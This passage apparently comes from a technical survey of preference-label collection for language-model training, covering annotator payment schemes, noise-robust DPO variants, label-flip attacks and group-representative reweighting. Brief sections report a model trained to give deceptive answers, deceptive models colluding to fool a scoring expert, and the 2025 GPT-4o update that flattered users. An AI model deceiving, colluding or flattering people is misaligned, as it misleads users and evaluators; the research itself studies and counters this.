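A developer can reduce its error by learning from the labels it collects. Han and colleagues' algorithm, DRAM, starts with a warm-up in which an outside expert supplies true labels and annotators earn a reward for matching them. The developer then estimates how one annotator's observation predicts another's, and builds an ambiguity set around the estimate. It solves the program for payments with a margin large enough for the whole set, keeps those payments for a period, and then re-estimates. Each period is twice as long as the last. The ambiguity set shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of items, and the margin shrinks with it.

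Regret here means what the developer pays beyond the annotators' costs. For $N$ annotators and $T$ items, there is a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$ that honesty is best for everyone throughout, and in that case expected regret is at most

$$O\!\left(N\sqrt{T}\,\log\frac{N\log T}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

The average overpayment per label therefore roughly halves when the number of items quadruples. Han and colleagues prove that any method with a comparable honesty guarantee has worst-case regret of at least order $N\sqrt{T}$, because it must keep paying extra to maintain that guarantee until it has learned people's beliefs.

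In a simulation with three annotators, three labels and a million items, honesty was the best strategy in every period of all 1,000 runs. The simulated annotators always told the truth, and the researchers calculated whether any of them could have gained by doing otherwise. The warm-up used about 100,000 items, each with an expert label that cost ten times as much as an annotator's effort on one item. Those labels would cost about a third as much as the annotators' work on all million items.

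The warm-up also requires that a flat reward for correct labels makes annotators honest, but it may not when harmful responses are rare. If 10 percent of responses are harmful, Han and colleagues' condition requires annotators to be at least 90 percent accurate. A developer could pay more for correctly spotting a harmful response, but would then need to know in advance roughly how rare such responses are.

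Han and colleagues assume that annotators care only about their pay for the current item. An annotator who plans ahead may want to seem less skilled than they are. Suppose Ana is 90 percent accurate on the cats and tigers but labels as if she were 80 percent accurate while the developer estimates her beliefs. Without the safety margin, the developer would then pay 0.208 for agreement instead of 0.156. When Ana returns to careful work, she earns 0.133 per picture for effort that costs her 0.1, until new labels correct the estimate. The safety margin covers a small number of such lies, but the theorem doesn't show that an annotator who plans ahead would keep the number small.

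### Large pools in place of a common prior

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to language models, so that the payment becomes a training reward. Several models answer a question. Another model, called the expert, predicts one model's answer $A_t$, first without help and then after seeing a second model's answer $A_s$. The second model's score is the improvement,

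$$\log \Pr(A_t\mid A_s) - \log \Pr(A_t),$$

added up over all the answers and experts. If all the models share a prior, honest answers form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected score. The scoring algorithm doesn't need to know the prior.

Models with different training data won't share a prior, and neither will people. Qiu and colleagues therefore let each participant and each expert have their own, drawn independently from the same population of priors. They also average the experts' probabilities before taking logarithms. Honesty is then an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the number of experts $m$ and the number of participants $n$ satisfy

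$$m,n \;\ge\; \frac{16(I_0+L_0)}{\varepsilon}\,\log\!\left(\frac{I_0+L_0}{\varepsilon}+\frac{|\mathcal A|}{\delta}\right).$$

Here $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of possible answers. On a logarithmic scale, $I_0$ bounds how strongly one participant's answer can predict another's, and $L_0$ bounds how much priors can differ on the probability of an answer. A lie that would fool one particular expert is unlikely to work against the average of many experts.

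The required numbers can be large. If nobody gives any of four options a probability below 1 percent, $I_0$ and $L_0$ can each be about 4.6. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the condition requires about 7,600 experts and as many participants. The proof refers to a term in $1/\varepsilon^2$, which would raise the number further. Larger numbers also don't help if the experts come from a different population than the participants and are all wrong about them in the same way.

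The experiments were far from these conditions. Four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them instructed to deceive, answered questions from a set of about 37,000, and the only expert was a model with 135 million parameters. Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers with high and low peer-prediction scores. It regained most of the lost accuracy, although the researchers used no correct answers in training. Rewards from a 7-billion-parameter model that judged the answers directly worked less well.

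Small experts often did better than large ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that an expert that can't solve a problem relies more on the other model's answer, so a misleading answer hurts its prediction more. In one test, peer prediction scores from a 0.5-billion-parameter expert had a correlation of 0.19 with correctness, compared with $-0.02$ for a judge of the same size. At 7 billion parameters the judge did better, with a correlation of 0.24 compared with $-0.16$ for peer prediction.

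The correlation between average score and average accuracy also varied by subject. It was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, 0.02 in the humanities and $-0.56$ in general knowledge. A 7-billion-parameter expert was vulnerable to collusion, giving deceptive answers higher scores than honest ones when at least two of the four models were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, a model that switched to deception on its own generally lowered its score, even when most of the others were deceptive.

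### When the truth arrives later

Some questions get a reliable answer eventually. A navigation company that asks drivers whether a road is congested can check road sensors later. Hao and Duan use such delayed answers to change how much each annotator counts. Annotators report a probability that the first response is correct, and the developer trains on the weighted average of their reports. Once the truth is known, it updates each weight by

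$$w_i^{t+1} = w_i^t\,\big(1-\alpha\,\ell_i^t\big),$$

where $\ell_i^t$ is the annotator's average squared error in that round.

Annotators maximize their expected weight by minimizing their expected squared error, which they do by reporting their true belief. This is not true under Hedge, a common alternative update in machine learning that multiplies the weight by $e^{-\eta\ell}$. Because this factor is not linear in the error, an annotator who is 90 percent sure would do best to report about 96 percent when $\eta = 1$.

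Unlike the annotators in Han and colleagues' model, these annotators look ahead and maximize their total expected weight over all $T$ rounds. Honesty remains best because each round's report is judged only against that round's facts. However, the proof doesn't cover annotators who care about their weight relative to everyone else's, which their influence depends on, or those who want the model to give a particular answer.

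With $\alpha = \tfrac23\sqrt{2\ln N/T}$, the total squared error of the weighted average exceeds that of the best single annotator by at most $3\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$. For five annotators and 20 rounds, this bound is 0.60 per round, while always answering "50 percent" would give an error of only 0.25 per round. The bound falls below 0.25 per round after about 116 rounds. In a 500-round project with five annotators, a newcomer who starts with a tenth of a rival's weight may need about 430 rounds to overtake the rival, even with an error that is lower by 0.1 per round.

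Mistakes in checking do limited harm. If the recorded truth is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, the best report differs from the annotator's belief by at most $\varepsilon$, and the average regret rises by at most $2\varepsilon$. For example, if the error rate is 10 percent, the best report for an annotator who is 90 percent sure of an answer is 82 percent, the chance that the record will agree with that answer.

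Hao and Duan tested the method by fine-tuning GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to tell whether a radio channel was busy. Over 20 rounds, the method beat the median and several other ways of weighting reports. Their measure counts the questions that the original model got wrong and the fine-tuned one got right, but doesn't subtract those where training introduced an error.

### Feedback from users, and matters of taste

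Chatbot companies also collect preferences from users, who receive no payment and may click on either response just to continue. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to filter out careless clicks. The company generates the two responses with different models, one stronger than the other. If attentive users prefer the stronger model's response with probability $\mu$, user $j$ chooses it with probability

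$$\tfrac12 + \eta_j\big(\mu-\tfrac12\big),$$

where $\eta_j$ runs from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. The company estimates each user's $\eta_j$ from their choices and trains only on the more attentive users. With $\mu = 0.74$ and 50 comparisons, an attentive user should choose the stronger model about 37 times and a careless one about 25 times, which is usually enough to tell them apart.

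Cai and Li simulated 400 users, using a reward model in place of careful judgment. Keeping only the 80 percent who seemed most attentive raised the trained model's win rate against the original from 63 to 67 percent in one test and from 67 to 73 percent in another. Filtering made no difference when both responses came from the same model, because $\mu$ is then one half and attention can't be inferred from choices.

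The analysis assumes that $\mu$ is known and the same for everyone. The filter removes careful users who like the weaker model's style half the time, along with users who click at random, because it can't tell them apart. The method also gives users no reason to pay attention, though Cai and Li suggest that companies could add rewards such as badges.

Peer prediction has a similar difficulty with taste. It requires a person's own opinion to be informative about other people's, though it doesn't require a correct answer. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) pay people according to how many pairs of items they rank in the same order as a randomly chosen peer. They designed the rule for people who must reduce a detailed opinion to a simple ranking, as annotators do when they choose between two essays. Their tests included a dataset of people's sushi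 preferences, where honest rankings tended to earn higher payments.

Annotators who know they are in the minority are harder to reward for honesty. Suppose 80 percent of annotators always prefer the shorter response and 20 percent always prefer the longer one, and the developer shows each pair in random order. Under the multi-task rule, which compares each annotator's labels with a random peer's, an honest annotator in the majority scores $0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3$ on average. One in the minority scores $0.2 - 0.5 = -0.3$ by being honest and 0.3 by pretending to prefer shorter responses. The Bayesian truth serum removes this incentive to lie but doesn't reward honesty either, because if everyone already knows that the split is 80 to 20, neither answer is more common than predicted and both score zero.

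If annotators were compared only with people who share their taste, both groups would earn more by labeling honestly, but the developer would first have to know which group each annotator belongs to. An annotator who cares about the model might accept lower pay to keep their preference in the data. But in a pool of thousands, one person's labels barely change the model, so pay would usually determine how annotators label. The minority would then label like the majority, and the trained model would give everyone only short responses.

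## Training losses that allow for wrong labels

Payments can give annotators a reason to read carefully and report their opinions honestly, but those opinions may change from day to day. In the position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check whether labels express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them.

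### How far annotators agree with themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues used two public datasets to check how consistently people score similar items. On a scale from 0 to 100, people scored chatbot responses in PRISM and the harmfulness of prompts in PluriHarms. When the same person had scored two very similar items, the researchers counted a gap of at least 15 points as inconsistent. They found inconsistent scores in 20 percent of 683 pairs from PRISM and 36 percent of 673 pairs from PluriHarms.

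The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, each scored by up to 100 people, and in four of those pairs one prompt was more harmful than the other. The three equivalent pairs are better evidence. In those, 29 percent of the paired scores differed by more than 15 points and 17 percent by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of it.

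In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the annotator had scored exactly the same prompt and response more than once. The researchers classed 57 percent of these as non-attitudes, a term from survey research for answers given without having an opinion. One person gave the same routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another 32 percent looked like opinions formed on the spot, which depend on what the annotator is thinking about at the time.

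The Bradley-Terry model treats inconsistent answers as weak preferences, whether they come from opinions formed on the spot or from non-attitudes. If an annotator picks A over B three times in four, the estimated preference for A is 1.1 in log-odds. Ghafouri and colleagues think this is often reasonable for opinions formed on the spot, but an annotator with a non-attitude has no preference to measure.

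PluriHarms annotators who were more consistent than the median also gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the rest. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. More labels from the same mix of people would not remove this difference. Part of the difference may arise because someone who scores everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers also leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would produce better reward models. Consistency checks can't detect someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" when the developer meant something broader.

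### Building doubt into the loss

A developer can train a model that does reasonably well even if the labels are somewhat wrong, without deciding which labels to trust. Distributionally robust optimization does this by minimizing the loss under the worst distribution in an ambiguity set, which contains the distributions that might be the true one. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to DPO. Earlier robust versions of DPO also guarded against unusual prompts and responses, but the paper's method, DPO-PRO, guards only against label errors because developers largely control the prompts and responses.

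For each pair of responses, the developer starts with a nominal probability $q$ that people prefer the first. This could be the share of several annotators who chose it, or the answers of an AI judge asked repeatedly. Let $m$ be the reward gap that the policy implies, as in ordinary DPO:

$$m = \lambda\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid s)}\right].$$

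A label for the first response then costs $\ell_1 = \log(1+e^{-m})$ and a label for the second costs $\ell_2 = \log(1+e^{m})$. The ordinary loss is $q\,\ell_1 + (1-q)\,\ell_2$. DPO-PRO allows the true probability $p$ to be anything that satisfies

$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \le \rho,$$

where the radius $\rho$ sets how much error to allow. The expected loss is linear in $p$, so the worst case is always at one end of this range. If the policy favors the first response, the worst case is that fewer people prefer it than the labels suggest. Since $\ell_2-\ell_1 = m$, the robust loss is

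$$q\,\ell_1 + (1-q)\,\ell_2 + e\,|m|, \qquad e = \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)},$$

with $e$ reduced where necessary to keep $p$ between 0 and 1. The extra term penalizes the policy for being confident, most heavily when the labels are evenly split. It takes almost no additional computation.

Suppose 70 percent of labels favor the first response and the developer allows an error of 0.1, which corresponds to $\rho \approx 0.048$. The true rate could then be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8.

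| Implied gap $m$ | Implied preference rate | Ordinary loss | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.41 | 60% | 0.632 | 0.673 |
| 0.85 | 70% | 0.611 | 0.696 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.727 | 0.927 |

The ordinary loss is lowest when the policy matches the labels at 70 percent, and the robust loss is lowest at 60 percent. If the true rate is 60 percent, matching the labels is slightly worse than having no preference.

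The effect on the model's behavior depends on the penalty weight $\lambda$. If the reference model gives the two responses equal odds, the policy produces the first response 60 percent of the time instead of 70 when $\lambda = 1$, and 98.3 percent instead of 99.98 when $\lambda = 0.1$. Few users would notice the second difference. The behavior changes substantially only when the range includes one half. If 55 percent of labels favored the first response, an allowed error of 0.1 would leave the policy at the reference odds, so it would learn nothing from the pair.

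### Results with flipped labels

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 60,000 comparisons. They treated a reward model's preference rates as the true ones and added noise equivalent to flipping a label with a fixed probability. They measured how often the reward model scored the trained model's response above the dataset's preferred response. DrDPO is an earlier robust method.

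| Loss | No noise | 30% flipped | 60% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| DrDPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 31.3% | 27.7% | 23.2% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

In Kim and colleagues' figures, DPO-PRO does worse than both other methods on this measure at 30 percent noise, although they write that it does better at every noise level. When GPT-4o-mini judged the responses instead, DPO-PRO did worse than both methods at 0 and 30 percent noise and better than both at 60 percent.

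The type of noise helps explain this. If 90 percent of people truly prefer a response and 30 percent of labels are flipped, 66 percent of labels favor it. The flips move the label rate toward one half, and the robust loss moves the policy further in the same direction, to 51 percent with $\rho = 0.1$. The true rate is also outside the ambiguity set, which runs from 51 to 81 percent. A developer who knew the flip rate could recover the true rate exactly, since $(0.66-0.3)/(1-0.6) = 0.9$. Some earlier methods assume the flip rate is known, but developers rarely know it.

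At 60 percent noise, only 42 percent of labels favor the same response, so most labels are wrong. Any loss that learns less from such labels does less damage. I therefore think the gains in that column come from learning less, and I don't take them as evidence that DPO-PRO recovers what people want.

In another test, models wrote rules for deciding which mothers a health program should phone. With 30 percent noise in the labels, DPO-PRO had a win rate of 64 percent, compared with 45 percent for DPO. Without noise, DPO led by 55 percent to 35 percent. Oddly, DPO-PRO's win rate nearly doubled when the researchers added noise, and chance may explain part of the difference.

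DPO-PRO also reduces to ordinary DPO when each pair has a single label, as in many datasets, because $q$ is then 0 or 1 and the range has no width. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing a 1 with a slightly smaller number, which restores some of the penalty.

### Doubting each ranking

Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, place the doubt on each individual label, so their loss works even with one label per prompt. The label is a ranking of several responses. With probability up to $\rho$, the true ranking may be anything else, which gives

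$$(1-\rho)\times\text{loss on the observed ranking} \;+\; \rho\times\text{loss on the worst ranking}.$$

The worst ranking is the reverse of the policy's own order, so the developer can find it by sorting. If a policy scores four responses at 3, 2, 1 and 0, the loss is 1.16 when the label agrees with that order and 7.16 when the label reverses it. A radius of 0.05 therefore adds 0.30 to the loss when the label agrees with the policy's order.

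With two responses, this loss can be compared directly with DPO-PRO. At the same 70 percent rate, with $\rho = 0.1$ and a policy that favors the first response, each of the seven labels in ten that agree with the policy loses a tenth of its weight to the opposite label. The three that disagree don't change because they are already the worst case. The effective rate falls to 63 percent, so an allowed error of 0.1 per label moves the policy by 7 points, compared with 10 under DPO-PRO.

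### Assuming that only some labels are bad

Other methods assume that most labels are fine and a limited number are badly wrong. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously*, add a separate noise term to the reward gap for each label and penalize the total size of these terms. Training then attributes the few labels that fit worst to noise. This caps each label's influence on the rewards at the penalty weight. In ordinary training, a label that the model considers only 5 percent likely has an influence of 0.95. With a penalty weight of 0.3, its influence falls to 0.3. They prove error rates on corrupted data that match the best known rates for clean data. But the cap also weakens sincere labels from people with unusual tastes, because the method can't distinguish these labels from mistakes.

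*Trim-K Robust-DPO*, which Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) propose in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, doesn't try to identify bad labels. It assumes that at most $K$ of $N$ labels are flipped, possibly by someone who chooses them to do the most damage. If the policy's log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, flipping a label shifts the training gradient by an amount that depends only on how far apart the two responses' features are. The developer can therefore calculate the possible damage from each flip before training, and remove the $K$ pairs where it is greatest. If $\delta$ is the largest possible damage among the remaining pairs, the surviving flips shift the average gradient by at most

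$$\frac{K\delta}{N-K}.$$

Removing pairs also introduces a bias. Yang and colleagues add the two effects and, assuming that training stays within a bounded region, derive a limit on how far the policy can end up from one trained with DPO on clean labels. The limit holds whichever $K$ labels are flipped.

Trimming helps when a few pairs have unusually large influence, but not when all pairs have the same influence. For example, if 1,000 pairs each have an influence of 1, 100 flips can shift the average gradient by 0.10 without trimming and by 0.11 after 100 pairs are removed. In tests with 160,000 comparisons and simple policies built on text features, researchers flipped 30 percent of the labels. When they flipped the most influential pairs, trimming reduced the divergence from the clean policy from 0.155 to 0.018. This is the most favorable case for trimming, because it discards the pairs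 that the attack targets. Against an attack designed to push the policy toward a chosen target, the divergence was 0.118 with trimming and a penalty on large changes, compared with 0.130 with the penalty alone.

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) also assumes a limit on the share of corrupted comparisons. Its method estimates a set of plausible rewards and trains the policy to do well under the worst of them, much as the pessimistic median rule does. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) uses win rates instead of rewards and looks for the policy with the highest win rate under the least favorable preferences in an ambiguity set. All pairs in that set share one error allowance, instead of each having its own as in DPO-PRO, so the worst case can concentrate the error on the pairs where it lowers the win rate most.

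### How much error to allow

If the only problem is too few labels, the developer can set the radius to the margin of sampling error. For a rate near 70 percent, the 95 percent margin of error is about 0.1 with 81 labels per pair. With ten labels per pair it is 0.28, so the range includes one half and the policy would ignore a split of seven to three. Developers who collect only a few labels per pair therefore have to accept less protection or learn very little.

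In *DARC*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) derive a radius of this kind for a method that is applied when the model answers and doesn't change training. The model generates $M$ candidate responses, and the system prefers those with high average ratings and little disagreement. With $n$ ratings per candidate and an accepted failure probability of $\delta$, the radius is of order $\log(M/\delta)/n$. The theory does not determine the exact constant, so they calibrate it on held-out data.

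More labels shrink such a radius toward zero. That shrinking is appropriate for sampling error but not for errors that annotators share. If lenient annotators make a prompt look 13 points less harmful than it is, thousands more labels from them would give the developer a narrow range around the wrong value.

The alternative is to try several radii and keep the one that works best, but the best radius need not be close to the noise rate. Wu and colleagues corrupted every training ranking by moving a worse response to the top, then measured how well an 8-billion-parameter model's rankings agreed with clean ones, where 1 is perfect agreement. The model scored 0.103 with no robustness, 0.146 with a radius of 0.05 and 0.076 with a radius of 0.10. With clean training labels, the same radii lowered the score from 0.362 to 0.347 and 0.340 respectively.

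*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) selects the radius differently, in simulations of general decision problems rather than language models. It checks how often the computed worst-case loss is at least as large as the actual loss, and enlarges the radius until this happens often enough. For preference labels, that check requires some comparisons whose labels can be trusted, because bias in noisy labels can't be detected from those labels alone.

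The guarantee no longer applies if the radius is too small. In the 70 percent example, if only 45 percent of people really prefer the first response, a policy that allows an error of 0.1 still favors it. Too large a radius wastes good labels, because a policy that allows an error of 0.2 or more doesn't favor the first response even when 70 percent of people really prefer it. Trim-K has the same problem. If $K$ is below the true number of flips, its guarantee no longer applies, and if $K$ is too high, it discards good data.

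### Lies that a robust loss can absorb

None of these losses gives annotators an incentive to label honestly. Suppose some annotators raise the recorded preference rate for their favorite response from 70 to 80 percent by always choosing it instead of labeling with their natural noise. With $\lambda = 1$ and equal reference odds, this raises the chance of that response by 10 percentage points under ordinary DPO and by 9 points under Wu and colleagues' loss with $\rho = 0.1$. Under DPO-PRO with the radius from the earlier example, the chance rises by 11 points, from 60 to 71 percent. DPO-PRO allows for less label error when labels are more one-sided, so it slightly increases the benefit of appearing unanimous.

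A robust loss can still limit the harm from strategic reports if few people make them. If liars supply at most a tenth of the labels on a pair, the recorded rate is within 0.1 of the rate that honest labels would have given, even if the liars coordinate. The limit on the worst-case loss then holds, although the liars may still gain. Strategyproofness for individuals gave no such protection against groups.

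This argument requires a limit on the share of labels that come from liars on each pair, not just in the whole dataset. Someone who provides 1 percent of all labels may provide the only label on every pair they see. Trim-K fits that case better because it limits the total number of flips. Either way, the developer has to guess how many people will lie, which depends on incentives. If everyone benefits from exaggerating, as they do under pooled training with noisy labels, the share of distorted labels could be close to 100 percent.

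### When honest feedback measures the wrong thing

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The rollout finished on April 25, and OpenAI began to reverse it on April 28. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of the episode.

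The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that such ratings can favor agreeable answers, and that the new reward and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This early assessment does not isolate the effect of the ratings. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

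Neither account suggests that users were lying or clicking at random. A thumbs-up can be a sincere reaction to a pleasant answer but a poor measure of whether the answer helped. The error is then large and affects most ratings in the same direction. Suppose 90 percent of ratings favor a flattering answer that only 40 percent of users would prefer on reflection. For DPO-PRO's range to include the true 40 percent, $\rho$ would have to be about 2.8. With $\rho$ that large, the policy would learn nothing from any pair whose ratings were less one-sided than 93 to 7.

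Tuning the radius on user data would probably not have helped either. Before launch, OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users, with measures that included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because the user tests looked good.

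## When the annotators do not match the population

Honest ratings can mislead a developer if they measure the wrong thing, as they did with GPT-4o, or if they come from annotators who don't represent the users. Suppose a behavior, such as adding a health warning to every answer about alcohol, raises the welfare of each person in group A by 1 and lowers the welfare of each person in group B by 1.5. If each group makes up half of the users, the behavior lowers average welfare by 0.25 and the developer should reject it. But if 70 percent of the annotators belong to A, the behavior seems to raise average welfare by $0.7\times 1 - 0.3\times 1.5 = 0.25$, so the developer accepts it. The developer makes this mistake whenever A makes up more than 60 percent of the annotators.

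As in the coin-toss example with Ana and Ben, an incentive guarantee doesn't prevent this error. With VCG charges, the provider would maximize the welfare of a population that is 70 percent A. The penalty for leaving the reference model also helps little unless it is strong. If the reference model shows the behavior half the time, then with $\lambda = 1$ the trained model shows it 56 percent of the time instead of 44, and with $\lambda = 0.1$ it does so 92 percent of the time instead of 8.

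### Who annotates

Experts who check facts don't need to resemble the public. But annotators can also supply evidence about a community's standards, and Coyne points out that they can do this simply by being a representative sample of the community, like respondents in a poll. Coyne also found that technical reports often justify design choices, including the choice of annotators, only in part or not at all. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) treats deciding what to estimate as the central statistical challenge, ahead of fitting a richer model.

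Two public datasets give more detail about their annotators. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers and links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), these people came from 75 countries through the recruitment website Prolific, and included 300 people each in the UK and the US, matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. The other countries had about 12 people each on average.

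*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) describes the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons from annotators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, balanced on age, gender and ethnicity in each country. The dataset could be very useful to a developer with users in those countries, but it has no annotators from anywhere else.

### Reweighting to known shares

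If the developer knows the true shares, the simplest remedy is to multiply each annotator's weight by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. In the example, members of A get a weight of $0.5/0.7 = 0.71$ and members of B get $0.5/0.3 = 1.67$. The behavior's estimated value returns to $-0.25$.

Reweighting makes the estimate noisier. If opinions vary equally within both groups, 100 annotators split 70 to 30 give an estimate as precise as 84 annotators from a balanced sample. With a split of 95 to 5, the estimate is only as precise as one from 19 balanced annotators. Reweighting also relies on the annotators in each group resembling the rest of that group. Suppose B's annotators are unusually tolerant crowdworkers who lose only 0.5 from the behavior. Reweighting then gives them more influence and still puts the behavior's value at $+0.25$.

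Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, borrow a method for choosing citizens' assemblies. They set quotas for US adults on seven attributes, including age, education and religion, and compute a lottery over panels of 145 PRISM participants that meet every quota to within 10 percent. The lottery makes the smallest chance of selection as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. The "Hard Panel" method draws one panel and trains only on its members' comparisons. The "Soft Panel" method keeps everyone and weights each person $i$ by their probability of selection $\pi_i$:

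$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{145}\sum_i \pi_i L_i,$$

where $L_i$ is the average training loss on that person's comparisons. This is exactly the Hard Panel loss averaged over the lottery. Averaging within each person first means that someone who labels 500 pairs counts no more than someone who labels 50.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and compared their behavior with a 75-clause constitution that a representative US panel had helped to write. Under six ways of combining the rankings, the Hard Panel model came first, and the Soft Panel model beat one trained on all of PRISM, unweighted. The differences grew with model size. The Hard Panel's lead over the Soft Panel is hard to interpret, though, because the two methods have the same objective on average and the researchers drew only one panel. The model trained on PRISM's US sample also beat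 the Soft Panel model.

The quotas apply to one attribute at a time. A panel of young women and old men could meet the quotas for both age and gender without including any young men. The panelists also came from the whole PRISM pool, so the panel matched US statistics but included people from other countries. If nationality affects what people want from a chatbot, these weights don't correct for it.

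### Protecting the worst-off group

A developer who doesn't know the shares can choose a rule that doesn't use them. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train for the group that the model serves worst:

$$\max_\pi\; \min_u\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(s,y)\big] - \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

In the example, this rule rejects the behavior because accepting it would leave B at $-1.5$, while rejecting it leaves both groups at 0. The sampling error does no harm. But the rule would also reject the behavior if B made up only 1 percent of users, and average welfare would then be 0.975 lower than if the behavior were accepted.

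Chakraborty and colleagues also infer the groups. Their algorithm assigns each annotator to whichever of several reward models best fits that person's labels, refits each model to its annotators' labels, and repeats. They prove a lower bound on how much a group loses when training uses a single reward model. The bound is larger when the group's preferences are more distinctive, and it is proportional to $1-\eta$, where $\eta$ is the group's share. It therefore only doubles as the share falls from one half to zero.

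Accuracy fell much more sharply in experiments that used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with different tastes. Accuracy here is how often a single reward model correctly predicted each group's choices.

| Ratio of annotators | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the harm to the minority had already occurred when majority annotators outnumbered minority annotators two to one. At ten to one, the reward model was less accurate than chance for the minority. With 7-billion-parameter models, MaxMin training raised the minority's win rate against the original model to 56 to 60 percent on three datasets, compared with about 45 percent for a single reward model trained at ten to one. A single reward model trained on equal numbers reached 52 to 54 percent,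 so much of the gap came from the unbalanced sample. Each test used only 50 prompts, and GPT-4 judged the responses.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the same idea directly to the DPO loss. For known groups $g$ with data $\mathcal{D}_g$, they solve

$$\min_\pi\; \max_{\alpha}\; \sum_g \alpha_g\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi;\mathcal{D}_g),$$

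where the weights $\alpha_g$ are nonnegative and add up to one. Training alternates between increasing the weight of groups with high losses and improving the policy for the weighted data. If the policy is linear in fixed features, the worst group's expected loss approaches the best possible value at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps.

A version with a squared loss was tested on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Compared with ordinary training, it improved loss and accuracy for the worst-performing country. In simulations, it also beat reweighting by group size when some groups' preferences were harder to learn. Reweighting by size doesn't account for that difficulty, and it has no effect when the groups are equally large.

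However, a group can have a high loss even when the model serves it well. Suppose 90 percent of one group's labels favor the first response, while another group doesn't care and splits evenly. The second group's loss can't fall below 0.693, and it reaches that level only if the model favors neither response. If both groups must share a model, minimizing the worst loss therefore produces such a model, which serves the first group much worse and benefits nobody. Ramesh and colleagues reduce this problem by adding the group's name to the prompt, so that the model can answer each group differently.

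### Preparing for several kinds of shift

The worst-group rule considers every possible mixture of groups, including mixtures in which everyone belongs to the same one. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, limit it to mixtures near the training shares. Their method also guards against changes in the prompts, by slightly altering each prompt's numerical representation in the direction that most increases the loss, and against wrong labels, with an ambiguity set for each label. The objective is

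$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\omega}\; \sum_g \omega_g\, R_g(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \tfrac12\sum_g|\omega_g-\alpha_g|\le\rho,$$

where $\alpha_g$ are now the training shares and $R_g$ is group $g$'s loss under the worst allowed prompts and labels.

In the opening example, applying a radius of 0.2 to welfare would let A's share fall from 70 to 50 percent, and the developer would correctly reject the behavior. With any radius below 0.1, the developer would still accept it. But if 70 percent of users really belonged to A, a radius of 0.2 would lead the developer to reject a behavior worth 0.25 per user.

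Jian and Yang prove that, for policies linear in fixed features, the gap between the trained parameters and those that infinite data would give has an upper bound that shrinks at a rate of about $n_{\min}^{-1/4}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of comparisons from the smallest group. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many comparisons from that group. The guarantee covers sampling error for a given radius but doesn't show how to choose the radius.

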